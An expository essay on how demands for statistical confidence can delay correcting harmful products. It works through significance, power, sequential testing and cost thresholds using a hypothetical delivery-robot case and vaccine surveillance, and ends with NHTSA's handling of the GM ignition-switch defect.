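# Whether demanding statistical confidence slows the correction of known harmful behavior

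## What has to be known before a flaw is corrected

When a product in use appears to be hurting people, its maker and regulators have to decide whether to change, restrict or withdraw it, and how much evidence they want first. In medicine, road safety and increasingly software, part of that evidence is a statistical comparison between the number of harmful events and the number that would have happened anyway. Requiring statistical confidence protects sound products from needless correction, but reaching it takes time, and the product usually stays in use meanwhile.

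In a hypothetical case, a company's delivery robot fails to stop for a man walking with a white cane on a city sidewalk, knocks him down and breaks his wrist. A shop's camera records the collision. The company apologizes but says its data do not show a problem, because its robots injure fewer pedestrians per delivery than bicycle couriers do and the collisions so far are no more than chance could explain. A disability group replies that anyone can watch the video.

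Both sides may be right, because "known harmful behavior" can mean at least four things:

- *Occurrence*: the robot did hit the man.
- *Excess*: the robots hit people more often than the baseline rate, meaning how often one would expect such collisions without the suspected flaw.
- *Root cause*: engineers have identified the mechanism that produces the failure to stop.
- *Remedy*: a proposed correction would remove the behavior.

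### What a single event can establish

Showing that a harmful event happened doesn't require statistics. The video shows a robot striking a person, and that remains true however many deliveries go smoothly. An investigator may still want to check whether the robot's own software or a remote operator was steering, but can settle that from logs and witnesses.

Collisions are an easy case because the injury visibly follows from the contact. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), written for American judges, contrasts traumatic injury with disease from toxic substances, where causation is often hard to establish and scientific evidence may be essential. If the man had developed a heart complaint while taking a new medicine, everyone could agree that he was ill, but his case alone would not show whether the medicine was responsible.

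Medical opinion is wary of single cases. According to *The clinical case report*, a review of the genre, a case report supplies a numerator with no denominator, so it cannot yield a rate. An uncontrolled observation may also be coincidence. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, accept that anecdotal reports usually need formal verification but hold that some do not. Regulators have often acted on such reports. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers 1953 to 2013, case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of the products. The share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% since 2000, although few products fall in that last period. These percentages describe what regulators did, and some of the withdrawals may have been mistakes.

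A single failure is stronger evidence when engineers can reproduce it. If they replay the robot's recorded sensor data through its software and the software again fails to brake, they have shown that the fault is in the software without needing a year of fleet records. But if the software brakes correctly in nine replays out of ten, they still have to estimate how often it fails.

### When the question is a rate

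Showing that a system causes excess harm requires numbers. A count of pedestrians hit by delivery robots, for example, means little until someone compares it with a baseline, because bicycle couriers hit pedestrians too.

Drug regulators make this comparison routinely. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), analysts divide the share of reports about one medicine that mention a particular adverse event by the share they would expect if the two were unconnected, which they estimate from reports about other medicines. A ratio above one suggests a closer look. Analysts often compare a cautious lower estimate of the ratio with the threshold instead, so that a high ratio based on a few reports is less likely to raise a signal. A signal is only a reason to investigate, because the patient's illness or another medicine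 may have caused the event.

The choice of baseline can decide the answer. The robot company compared its fleet with bicycle couriers and counted all pedestrians, while the disability group cares about how the robots behave around people with canes. A fleet can be safer than couriers overall and still be dangerous to blind people, and an overall injury rate would not reveal that danger.

How much statistical evidence it makes sense to ask for depends on how common the harm is without the flaw. If the harm almost never occurs without it, very few cases are enough. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page describes a list of "designated medical events", which are serious conditions often caused by medicines. Assessors review reports of these events regardless of the statistical criteria, because a medicine is a likely cause even before the reports are counted.

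### Significance, false alarms and missed flaws

A result is statistically significant if it would be rare when there is no real difference, with the threshold for "rare" fixed in advance. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual that American judges consult, use the example of a coin that lands heads 532 times in 1,000 tosses. A fair coin lands heads at least that often only 2.3% of the time. Someone testing only for a bias toward heads, using the conventional 5% threshold chosen beforehand, would call the result significant. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that the threshold be set before the data arrive because it is part of the study's design.

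The 2.3% is calculated by assuming that the coin is fair, so it cannot be the probability that the coin is fair. Similarly, a significant result at the 5% level does not make it 95% certain that the robots are dangerous.

Any threshold risks two kinds of error. We might correct a system that did not have the suspected flaw, which is a false alarm, or leave a real flaw in place because the evidence never passed the threshold, which is a missed flaw. The European Medicines Agency says that very low thresholds in drug monitoring can produce more signals than staff can manage, each more likely to be false, and so draw effort away from the real ones, and that thresholds set too high delay or prevent the discovery of real reactions.

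The company's caution is partly justified, then. Anyone who watches enough products will see alarming patterns by chance. If a coin landed heads on all of its first ten tosses, that would be strong evidence of bias, as Kaye and Stern point out, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. But a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses should be expected. A regulator who follows thousands of devices and reacts to every cluster will correct some that have nothing wrong with them.

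### Why a clean result may mean nothing

The company's statement that its figures "do not show a problem" is reassuring only if it had enough data to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose one collision per 100,000 deliveries is normal, and the fleet has had two collisions in 100,000 deliveries. If collisions happen at random, only four or more would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the robots had a flaw that doubled the risk, the chance of seeing four or more collisions would be only about 14%. The test would therefore miss the flaw about six times out of seven, leaving it uncorrected.

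Kaye and Stern recommend describing such a result as "inconclusive rather than negative". Greenland and colleagues warn that even a large effect may be "drowned in noise" in a small study. At the usual 95% confidence level, the two collisions in the example are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter of normal to seven times normal. A company would be wrong to read this as evidence of safety, because there is too little data to tell.

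Evidence of safety is possible, but it takes a different kind of analysis. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no difference, but not for it. To show that any difference is too small to matter, the company would need something like an equivalence test. It would first state the largest increase in risk it considers negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger. This does not discredit significance tests. *Statistical significance and its critics* defends them while accepting that a nonsignificant result does not prove the absence of an effect, and proposes teaching people about this error instead of discarding the tool. After ten million deliveries, a test would almost certainly detect a doubling of the collision rate, so a nonsignificant result would be reassuring. How long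 a fleet takes to collect enough data depends on how rare the harm is and how large an increase one wants to detect.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Institutions use two rules to decide what to do with an inconclusive result, because statistics can't settle that question. The burden of proof determines which party must supply the evidence, and that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be.

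Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the data. Two collisions in 100,000 deliveries will not prove either that the robots hit people too often or that they do not. The robots therefore keep running if the burden is on the disability group and stop if it is on the company.

The standard of proof is different from the significance threshold, although people often confuse the two. Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more probable than not. Some commentators have proposed matching that standard by choosing a significance cutoff at which false positives and false negatives are equally likely. Kaye and Stern reject this argument as fallacious because neither error rate is the probability that the claim is true. Based on the video and a repeated failure in the laboratory, a judge or a safety board could reasonably find it more probable than not that the robot has a flaw, even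 if the fleet data showed no significant difference. Legal requirements vary by type of product.

### Causes and cures

Engineers usually find a root cause by inspecting the system itself. They might discover that the robot's software classifies a white cane as a signpost and predicts that it will stay still. A statistically significant excess of collisions can justify a search, but it does not identify the mechanism. Engineers can also find the mechanism in a code review before anyone has been hurt, when there is no collision rate to measure.

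Some corrections can be made before the cause is diagnosed. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on running large online services, tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause and instead get the system working as well as it can, for example by diverting traffic or switching off parts of it. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* explains that a team with only problem-specific fixes cannot help its users until it understands the problem in detail, so it should prepare broader measures beforehand. This advice was written for cases where nobody doubts that something has gone wrong, so it applies to the robot once people accept that the robot is at fault, but helps less while that is still in dispute.

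Whether a remedy works is again partly a statistical question, and often a harder one. If the flawed robots hit two people per 100,000 deliveries, a few months without a collision after a software change are weak evidence that the change worked. Knowing the root cause can shorten the wait, because engineers can replay the recorded encounter and see whether the new software brakes. They still have to check that the robots have not started stopping in the middle of a crossing because of signposts. With language models, the link between a change and its effect is looser. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment Corrections* that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove a dangerous capability.

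### The range of corrections

How much anyone needs to know depends on what they propose to do. The main options, applied to the robots, look like this:

| Correction | Example | Cost to users | How easily reversed | What it depends on knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice to cane users and their organizations | Low, but people at risk must protect themselves | Easy to retract, though a scare may linger | Occurrence |
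| Interim measure: a temporary restriction or safeguard while evidence or a full correction is awaited | Walking pace only; no busy streets | Moderate, and rising with time | Easy | Occurrence, and a rough idea of when the danger arises |
| Patch: a change to deployed software or to a model, meant to remove a flaw | New braking software | Low if it works; possible new faults | Fairly easy if the old version still runs | Usually the root cause, plus tests of the remedy |
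| Rollback: a return to an earlier version | Last month's software | Loss of newer features and repairs | Easy | That the earlier version lacked the flaw |
| Recall: a formal correction or removal of a product already in use | Every robot repaired or disabled | From trivial (a software update) to very high | Slow where hardware is involved | Which units have the flaw, and what would put them right |
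| Withdrawal | No further supply of the robots | Very high for people who depend on them | Hard once customers have left | That the harm outweighs the benefit |

The legal definitions are less consistent. For products under the US Food and Drug Administration, the Code of Federal Regulations defines a recall as a "removal or correction", and a correction can mean repairing the product, relabeling it or monitoring patients while the product stays where it is. A "market withdrawal" under the same rules involves a minor violation or none. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, and its definition of recall includes disabling a system that customers already have. Readers therefore can't tell much about how drastic a step was from the word "recall" in a headline.

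O'Brien, Ee and Williams distinguish more interim options for AI models that customers reach over the internet. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, switch off features, filter outputs, forbid high-stakes uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests and then learns that people are using the model for a destabilization campaign. It restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, and lifts the restriction some months later. A full shutdown is more drastic, because it can break customers' applications and drive them to competitors, and in some industries it could cause deaths. These harms grow as more people depend on a model, so a correction may do more damage if the developer waits for better evidence.

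Blunt measures require little knowledge of the fault, but they tend to burden users more while they last. A precise patch has little effect on users, but developing one requires an understanding of the fault. A demand for statistical significance is therefore easier to defend before a withdrawal, which is hard to undo, than before a temporary speed limit. But a temporary restriction based on a false alarm also harms people by depriving them of a service they relied on, and it may last until someone produces the evidence to lift it.

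The detection delay is the time from the start of a flaw until the evidence passes the threshold for action. People are exposed to the flaw for longer than that, since a company may also spend time designing a repair, arguing about the cost or avoiding the subject. To assess a real delay, one has to ask which of the four kinds of knowledge the decision-makers already had, which they were waiting for, and how much of the wait was spent obtaining statistical confidence. One also has to ask whether a faster correction would have prevented harm or introduced a new fault.

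## How much delay a confidence requirement adds

The time needed to reach statistical confidence depends on how rare the harm is, how much it has increased, how heavily people use the product, and how much confidence is demanded. For a simple flaw, the wait can be calculated, but it helps to ask first how much confidence is needed.

### The probability that justifies a correction

Let q be the probability that the delivery robots really have the suspected flaw, C the cost of a needless correction, and L the loss from leaving a real flaw in place. If the company corrects the robots, its expected cost is (1 − q) × C, because 1 − q is the chance that they were sound. If it leaves them alone, its expected cost is q × L. Correcting is therefore cheaper whenever

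q > C / (C + L)

Suppose that slowing robots to walking pace would waste $10,000 if they had no flaw, while leaving a real flaw alone would lead to $90,000 worth of injuries. The company should slow them down once the probability of a flaw passes 10%. Requiring a 95% probability is right only if a needless correction would be 19 times as bad as leaving a real flaw alone. That might be true of withdrawing a medicine that patients depend on because it is suspected of causing a mild rash, but it is unlikely to be true of a temporary speed limit that might prevent broken bones.

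Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This equals C/(C + L), with H as C and B as L. Because B is a net benefit, L includes only the harm that the correction would prevent. If new braking software would stop only half of the collisions, L falls to $45,000 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for factories, which compares the cost of approving a bad production process with the cost of rejecting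 a good one.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows C and L precisely. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) plots expected cost against the strictness of a significance test, and finds that a stricter threshold can raise or lower the cost depending on the ratio between the two errors. It also concludes that many practical situations make such an analysis unworkable or of little use. But a company that insists on 95% has already taken a position on the ratio, whether or not it has done the sum, and one can at least ask whether a ratio of 19 to 1 is plausible. (Some philosophers argue on more general grounds that the costs of error should set the standard of evidence.)

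### Why a p-value of 0.05 does not mean 95%

The cost rule requires the probability of a flaw. A p-value, such as the 2.3% in the coin-tossing example, is not that probability, because it is calculated by assuming that there is no real difference. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the flaw is real than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds of a flaw before seeing the data by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the data, which can be converted to a probability.

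*The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) calculates these odds for a standard comparison of two groups with 78% power. A p-value of 0.05 corresponded to odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of a real effect, not the 19 to 1 that people tend to assume. The chance that the result was a false positive was 26% if a real effect was as likely as not beforehand, and 76% if it had only a 10% chance of being real. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives a formula for the highest odds a p-value can support, 1/(−e × p × ln p), which comes to 2.44 to 1 at 0.05. This is lower than Colquhoun's 3 to 1 because the two papers make different assumptions about how large a real effect would be.

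Greenland and colleagues point out that many statisticians do not accept likelihood ratios as the gold standard and regard p-values as a sound way to control how often a decision rule errs. Colquhoun's percentages are for a result with a p-value almost exactly 0.05. If we count every result at or below 0.05, the 26% falls to 6% and the 76% to 36%. An agency that corrects every product with a significant result can use the lower figures to estimate how many of those corrections are needless, but a safety board judging one borderline result needs the higher ones.

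Suppose the robots' engineers thought a flaw 10% likely and then obtained a p-value of 0.05. On Colquhoun's figures, the probability of a flaw is now about 24%, which is well above the 10% threshold for a speed limit but well below the 50% threshold for any correction that would cost as much as the flaw.

### Counting until the evidence is strong enough

In a conventional test, the analyst chooses the amount of data in advance and analyzes it once. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a method for checking the data after every observation and stopping as soon as there is enough.

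Suppose a harm normally occurs once in 100,000 uses and the suspected flaw would double the rate. The analyst keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. Each harmful event doubles the ratio, because the event is twice as probable if the flaw is real. Every 100,000 harmless uses multiply it by about 0.37. The analyst stops when the ratio reaches either of two preset boundaries, as described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*. If α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β the permitted chance of missing a real flaw, the upper boundary is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower one β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, the analyst declares a flaw when the ratio reaches 18 and clears the product when it falls to about 0.105.

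The average wait follows from how quickly the evidence accumulates. If the flaw is real, 100,000 uses produce two harmful events on average. Each adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm of the ratio, and the harmless uses subtract 1. The net gain is 0.386 per 100,000 uses, which is the information the data supply. The average number of uses needed is then

[(1 − β) × ln((1 − β)/α) + β × ln(β/(1 − α))] / information per use

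With a 5% limit on false alarms the top line is 2.38, and with a 0.1% limit it is 5.89. The results are:

| If the flaw is real | 5% false-alarm limit | 0.1% false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average uses before a decision | 615,000 | 1.5 million |
| Extra people harmed meanwhile | 6 | 15 |
| Wait at 10 million uses a day | 1.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Wait at 2,000 uses a day | 10 months | 2 years 1 month |

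Making the false-alarm limit fifty times stricter makes the wait only about two and a half times longer, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the limit. The added wait is a couple of hours for a popular online service, but well over a year for a device with 2,000 uses a day.

The flaw harms the same number of people during the test however heavily the product is used, because the analyst needs the same number of uses. Any delay after the test does more harm when the product is used more. At 10 million uses a day, the flaw harms 100 extra people for each day of delay, while at 2,000 uses a day it takes 50 days to harm one. A very popular product reaches the required number of uses quickly, so its company can seldom blame a long delay on the need for statistical confidence, at least for a harm this common.

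The stricter limit still results in nine more people being harmed if the flaw is real, but it lowers the chance of correcting a sound product from 5% to 0.1%. If the flaw is as likely to be real as not, the stricter limit is worthwhile only if a needless correction is at least as bad as about 190 injuries.

No other test would shorten these waits by much. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test. A conventional test with the 5% and 10% limits would need about 1.24 million uses, twice as many as the sequential test, so a company that insists on a fixed-size study may add delay without gaining confidence. But the sequential test can take longer on average than the conventional one if the true rate lies between the two that the analyst is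 comparing, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

The delay usually depends more on the size of the flaw than on the false-alarm limit. A flaw that raised the harm rate tenfold would yield about 36 times as much information per use as one that doubled it. A flaw that raised the rate by only 10% would yield an eightieth as much as one that doubled it, so even with the 5% limit the analyst would need about 49 million uses, which would take 67 years at 2,000 uses a day.

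### When a flaw appears partway through

Wald's test assumes that the product was either flawed or sound from the first observation. But flaws often appear later, at an unknown time, because of a software update or a worn part. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain that a "trigger-happy" monitor watching for such a change raises too many false alarms, while one who tries too hard to avoid them takes a long time to notice a real change.

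The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The analyst adds up the evidence for a flaw as in Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero. Without this floor, if a product had run safely for five years, evidence of a new flaw would have to outweigh all five years before anyone noticed it.

Because the monitoring never ends, even a sound product will eventually set off an alarm. The analyst therefore chooses γ, the average interval between false alarms, instead of a single false-alarm probability. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how well any such procedure can do. When γ is large, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

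ln γ / information per observation

and CUSUM comes close to this minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition. Each observation after the change contributes a certain amount of evidence on average, and a monitor who wants false alarms to be as rare as γ has to collect ln γ of it before stopping.

If the harm rate doubles as before, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 600,000 uses to the delay (ln 10 divided by 0.386 per 100,000). This is again an hour and a half for the busy service and ten months for the rarely used device. If an agency follows a thousand such products and wants no more false alarms in total than it would accept from one, it has to make false alarms a thousand times rarer for each product. That adds about 1.8 million uses to every delay.

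Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, checked the relationship by simulation. They shifted the average of a noisy signal by half a standard deviation and plotted CUSUM's worst-case delay against the logarithm of the false-alarm interval. The plot was a straight line with the predicted slope, so making the interval ten times longer adds about 18 observations to the delay.

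The formula also suggests that better measurement can save more time than a laxer threshold, since doubling the information per observation halves the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies Lorden's bound to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. A detector that could directly measure whether each token (a word or part of a word) was false would need only about one token to detect the change. Real detectors need more because they have to infer this from indirect signs.

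### When nothing has happened yet

A company may have no harmful events to count. If the true risk per use is r, the chance of seeing no events in n uses is (1 − r) to the power n. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so analysts use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the risk, which is called the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

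*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30 and adds that one has to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when an adverse effect turns up only after a drug is on sale, regulators use the rule to state how common it is. Paradoxically, an effect that no trial participant suffered may then look more common than it is.

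The rule works best when the harm hardly ever happens without the flaw. Suppose the company patches the robots and wants to show that collisions are below the flawed rate of two per 100,000 deliveries. By the rule of three, it needs 150,000 deliveries without a collision. But if the patch works perfectly and collisions return to their normal rate of one per 100,000, the chance of that is only 22%. The company will probably have to collect more data and compare rates.

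### Looking at the data again and again

People who monitor a product want to check it often, but frequent checks produce more false alarms. If an analyst tests each week's new data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing all the data accumulated so far each week raises the chance less, because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%.

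Vaccine monitors deal with this by fixing the total chance of a false alarm in advance and dividing it among successive looks at the data. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives a small example. Analysts compare the four weeks after vaccination with the following eight weeks, so an event unrelated to the vaccine has a one in three chance of falling in the first period. At the first look there are four events, and the analysts raise a signal only if all four fall in that period. At the second look there are seven events in total, and at least five must fall in that period. The chance of a false alarm across both looks is 4.9%, within the 5% limit.

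Wald's test would also allow repeated looks, but the analyst has to guess the size of the increase in risk beforehand. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, explain that a wrong guess can delay a signal or hide it. The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, avoids this guess by using whichever increase best fits the data at each look. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how analysts calculate the critical value before they start, from the planned number of looks and the data they expect at each one. They raise a signal as soon as the evidence passes that value.

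The American Vaccine Safety Datalink, which pools health records from several insurers, has run sequential tests since 2005. According to Gandhi and colleagues, who work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, it soon found an increased risk of seizures in young children given a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, and health authorities switched to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. In the same year, reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, were rising after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink found no association, and vaccination continued. Both successes were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it fails.

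*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues tested maxSPRT on six years of past records from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known harm for four of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls. However, the researchers knew which harms to look for, and two controls were too few to show much about the false-alarm rate.

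Analysts can now also use methods that don't require them to schedule in advance when they will check the data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" tests, which remain valid however often analysts check and whatever their reason for stopping. One variant responds only to changes that make a system perform worse, so a harmless change in its users does not trigger a costly intervention.

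### When waiting pays

The cost rule compares correcting now with never correcting, but a company can also wait for more data and then decide. Health economists have a way to value that option. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* starts with the value of the new information and subtracts the cost of the study and the health benefits that patients forgo while it runs. Waiting is worthwhile if the result is positive.

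More information is useful only if it could change the decision. If the company would impose a speed limit whenever the probability of a flaw is above 10%, the probability is now 60%, and next month's data could not bring it below 40%, the company will impose the limit anyway and gains nothing by waiting.

When the data could change the decision, whether to wait for them depends on the probabilities and harms involved. Suppose that a needless recall of the robots would do as much damage as 100 injuries and that an uncorrected flaw would eventually cause 300. The threshold for a recall is then 25%. If the probability of a flaw is 30%, the expected harm from an immediate recall is equivalent to 70 injuries. Running Wald's test first, with the 5% and 10% limits, lowers that to about 14, including the injuries during the test and the chance that it gives the wrong answer. The company should therefore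 wait, even though the probability is already above the threshold. If the probability of a flaw is 90%, the expected harm is equivalent to 10 injuries with an immediate recall and more than 30 with testing first, so the company should recall the robots at once.

*Putting the substance in substantial evidence* works through a similar calculation for a new treatment. Two more years of research would save patients 435.5 years of good health by making a wrong decision less likely, but the delay would lose 127.4 years, leaving a net gain of 308.1. This gain depends on 5,000 later patients benefiting from the better decision. With few patients left to treat, the same study would do more harm than good.

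One can often act and collect data at the same time. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* compares approving a treatment while research continues with withholding it until the research is done. Withholding makes more sense when approval would be hard to reverse, would involve large unrecoverable costs, or would prevent researchers from collecting more data. A temporary speed limit on the robots is easy to reverse, so the first two reasons hardly apply. The third might, because watching robots move at walking pace reveals little about how they brake at full speed, though the company could still test that on a closed track.

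### What the formulas leave out

All of these calculations assume that analysts know how many people were harmed and how many uses there were, but outside a laboratory they often know neither.

Suppose the company takes its baseline rate from complete accident records but hears about only half of its own robots' collisions. A flaw that doubles the rate will look like normal operation. An analyst who thinks the chance of missing the flaw is 10% will miss it about 95% of the time, and collecting more data will not help. If the baseline is under-reported to the same degree, the comparison is fair but takes twice as many deliveries. Overestimating the number of deliveries has the same effect as missing collisions, and publicity can have the opposite effect by prompting people to report events they would once have ignored. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*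 cites regulatory guidance against calculating an effect's frequency from voluntary reports for this kind of reason.

More testing does not always reduce uncertainty about exposure either. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, which counts the cost of delay in testing chemicals, notes that even perfect knowledge of a substance's toxicity would leave people's exposure to it just as uncertain.

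Baseline rates can also change. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers tested their method, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the reverse of what they expected from earlier studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a strong trend in recorded seizure rates, probably because data collection had improved. Gandhi and colleagues also note that early recipients of a vaccine tend to be at higher risk. They report that monitors found a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome soon after the shingles vaccine Shingrix was launched, but the increase did not last.

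Records also arrive late and change afterward. Some Datalink studies have waited 12 weeks for nearly complete data, far longer than the hour and a half the busy service needs for its test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimated the missing records from past patterns instead of waiting. Corrections to the records can also undo a signal. In Silva and Maro's example, if one of the four events after vaccination turns out to have happened in the later period, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the recorded one by chance rises from 1.2% to 11%.

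A confidence requirement can be met only if someone is collecting data. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue for more statistical testing because existing checks are often manual, sporadic and made only after something has gone wrong.

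## General Motors ignition switches: an investigation refused for want of a trend

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does collect data on products already in use. In November 2007 its officials relied partly on those data when they declined to investigate air bags that had failed to inflate in General Motors (GM) cars. GM recalled the cars more than six years later. The officials never ran a proper statistical test, and they also misread evidence that required no statistics, so this is not simply a case of people dying while an agency waited for statistical proof.

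### How a key could disable the air bags

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory", a position that powers the radio but not the engine. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash.

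GM notified NHTSA of the first recall on February 7, 2014, and soon widened it. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of the agency by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports that by June 2015 GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* reports at least 124 deaths. An approved claim does not prove that the switch caused the death. An investigation opened in late 2007 also could not have prevented all of the known fatal crashes, which go back to 2005.

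### From complaint to investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation learns about defects mainly from drivers' complaints. Manufacturers also send it "early warning" data every quarter, including warranty claims and reports of deaths and injuries. A separate NHTSA team studies more than 130 crashes a year in detail.

When the Inspector General's auditors visited, one employee read every complaint first. In 2014 he read about 330 a day, deciding within seconds whether each deserved a closer look. He passed about a tenth of them to eight screeners who were more specialized. A screener who suspected a defect could propose an investigation, and senior officials could accept the proposal, decline it or refer it to a panel.

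In 2007, the panel was deciding only whether to open a formal investigation, which falls well short of a recall. David Friedman, NHTSA's acting administrator when GM recalled the cars, explains in *Statement of the Honorable David Friedman* (2014) that in an investigation, staff first interview owners and request information from the manufacturer, then run engineering tests if the evidence warrants them.

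### The refusal of November 2007

In early 2007 NHTSA analysts found 43 incidents in which Cobalt air bags might have failed to inflate in a crash. That September a screener proposed investigating the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. The chief of the screening division supported the proposal. Claybrook (2014), a former head of NHTSA, quotes an email in which the chief described a pattern of failures "that does not exist in their peers". GM had told NHTSA that it saw no particular pattern.

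One of NHTSA's air-bag investigators disagreed with the division chief. He had analyzed the complaints and concluded that the Cobalt and Ion had about the same rate of air-bag failures as similar cars. NHTSA measured this rate as the number of complaints about injury crashes in which the air bags did not deploy, per car per year on the road. Friedman later testified that the Cobalt was "a little bit above average" and that several other models were significantly higher, according to the hearing record in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015).

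The panel declined the proposal without recording why. Staff told the auditors that panel members had another explanation for the failures, that the drivers had not worn seat belts and the cars had left the road. Manufacturers design air bags not to inflate in some crashes of this kind, because inflating them could do more harm than good.

NHTSA's associate administrator for enforcement, who had not attended the panel's meeting, wrote that the fatal crashes made this look like "one we want to jump on". The panel had asked for continued monitoring, but the screener assigned to do this left in 2008 and nobody took over.

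The peer comparison was weak evidence that the cars were sound. Neither Friedman nor the auditors mention a significance threshold for it, or any estimate of how large a problem it could have missed. Suppose that a car model without the defect would be expected to draw 10 such complaints, and that the switch raised the expected number to 15. An analyst testing at the 5% level would need at least 16 complaints to call the excess significant, and would have only a 43% chance of seeing that many.

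The comparison also combined air bags that had failed with air bags that had correctly stayed shut. Every model has some air bags that correctly stay shut, and these can make it hard to notice a smaller number of failures caused by a bad switch. If analysts had counted only crashes in which the key had moved out of "run", the baseline rate would probably have been much lower and a few cases would have stood out. But they had no reason to count that way unless they already suspected the switch.

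### Fewer complaints, and no "actionable trend"

In February 2010, new complaints prompted a screener to reconsider the proposal. The air-bag investigator updated his figures and found that the complaint rate for 2005 and 2006 Cobalts had fallen by nearly half, and the screener dropped the idea.

A falling complaint rate is little evidence that a switch is safe, because a weak spring does not get stronger with age. GM's engineers found a similar decline. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, an internal GM presentation with data up to October 2013, gives 0.86 reported failures per 100,000 cars a year for 2005 to 2008 and 0.20 for 2009 to 2013. The engineers still listed a safety recall as the likely action, because by then they had connected the failures to the switch.

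NHTSA also had less reassuring figures from 2011, when its analysts compared 22 models with possible air-bag problems. The Cobalt ranked fifteenth for consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the manufacturers' reports. These rankings were a reason to look again at the Cobalt, but they did not prove a defect, since a popular car might rank high simply because there are more of them.

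In March 2012, July 2013 and August 2013, screeners reviewed complaints about a Cobalt and two Ions whose air bags had not inflated. Each time they wrote "no actionable trend indicated" without explaining why.

### What the crash files already contained

In October 2006 a Cobalt ran off a road in Wisconsin and hit trees, killing two young women. The state trooper who reconstructed the crash concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" and prevented the air bags from inflating. The trooper had also searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off on the road.

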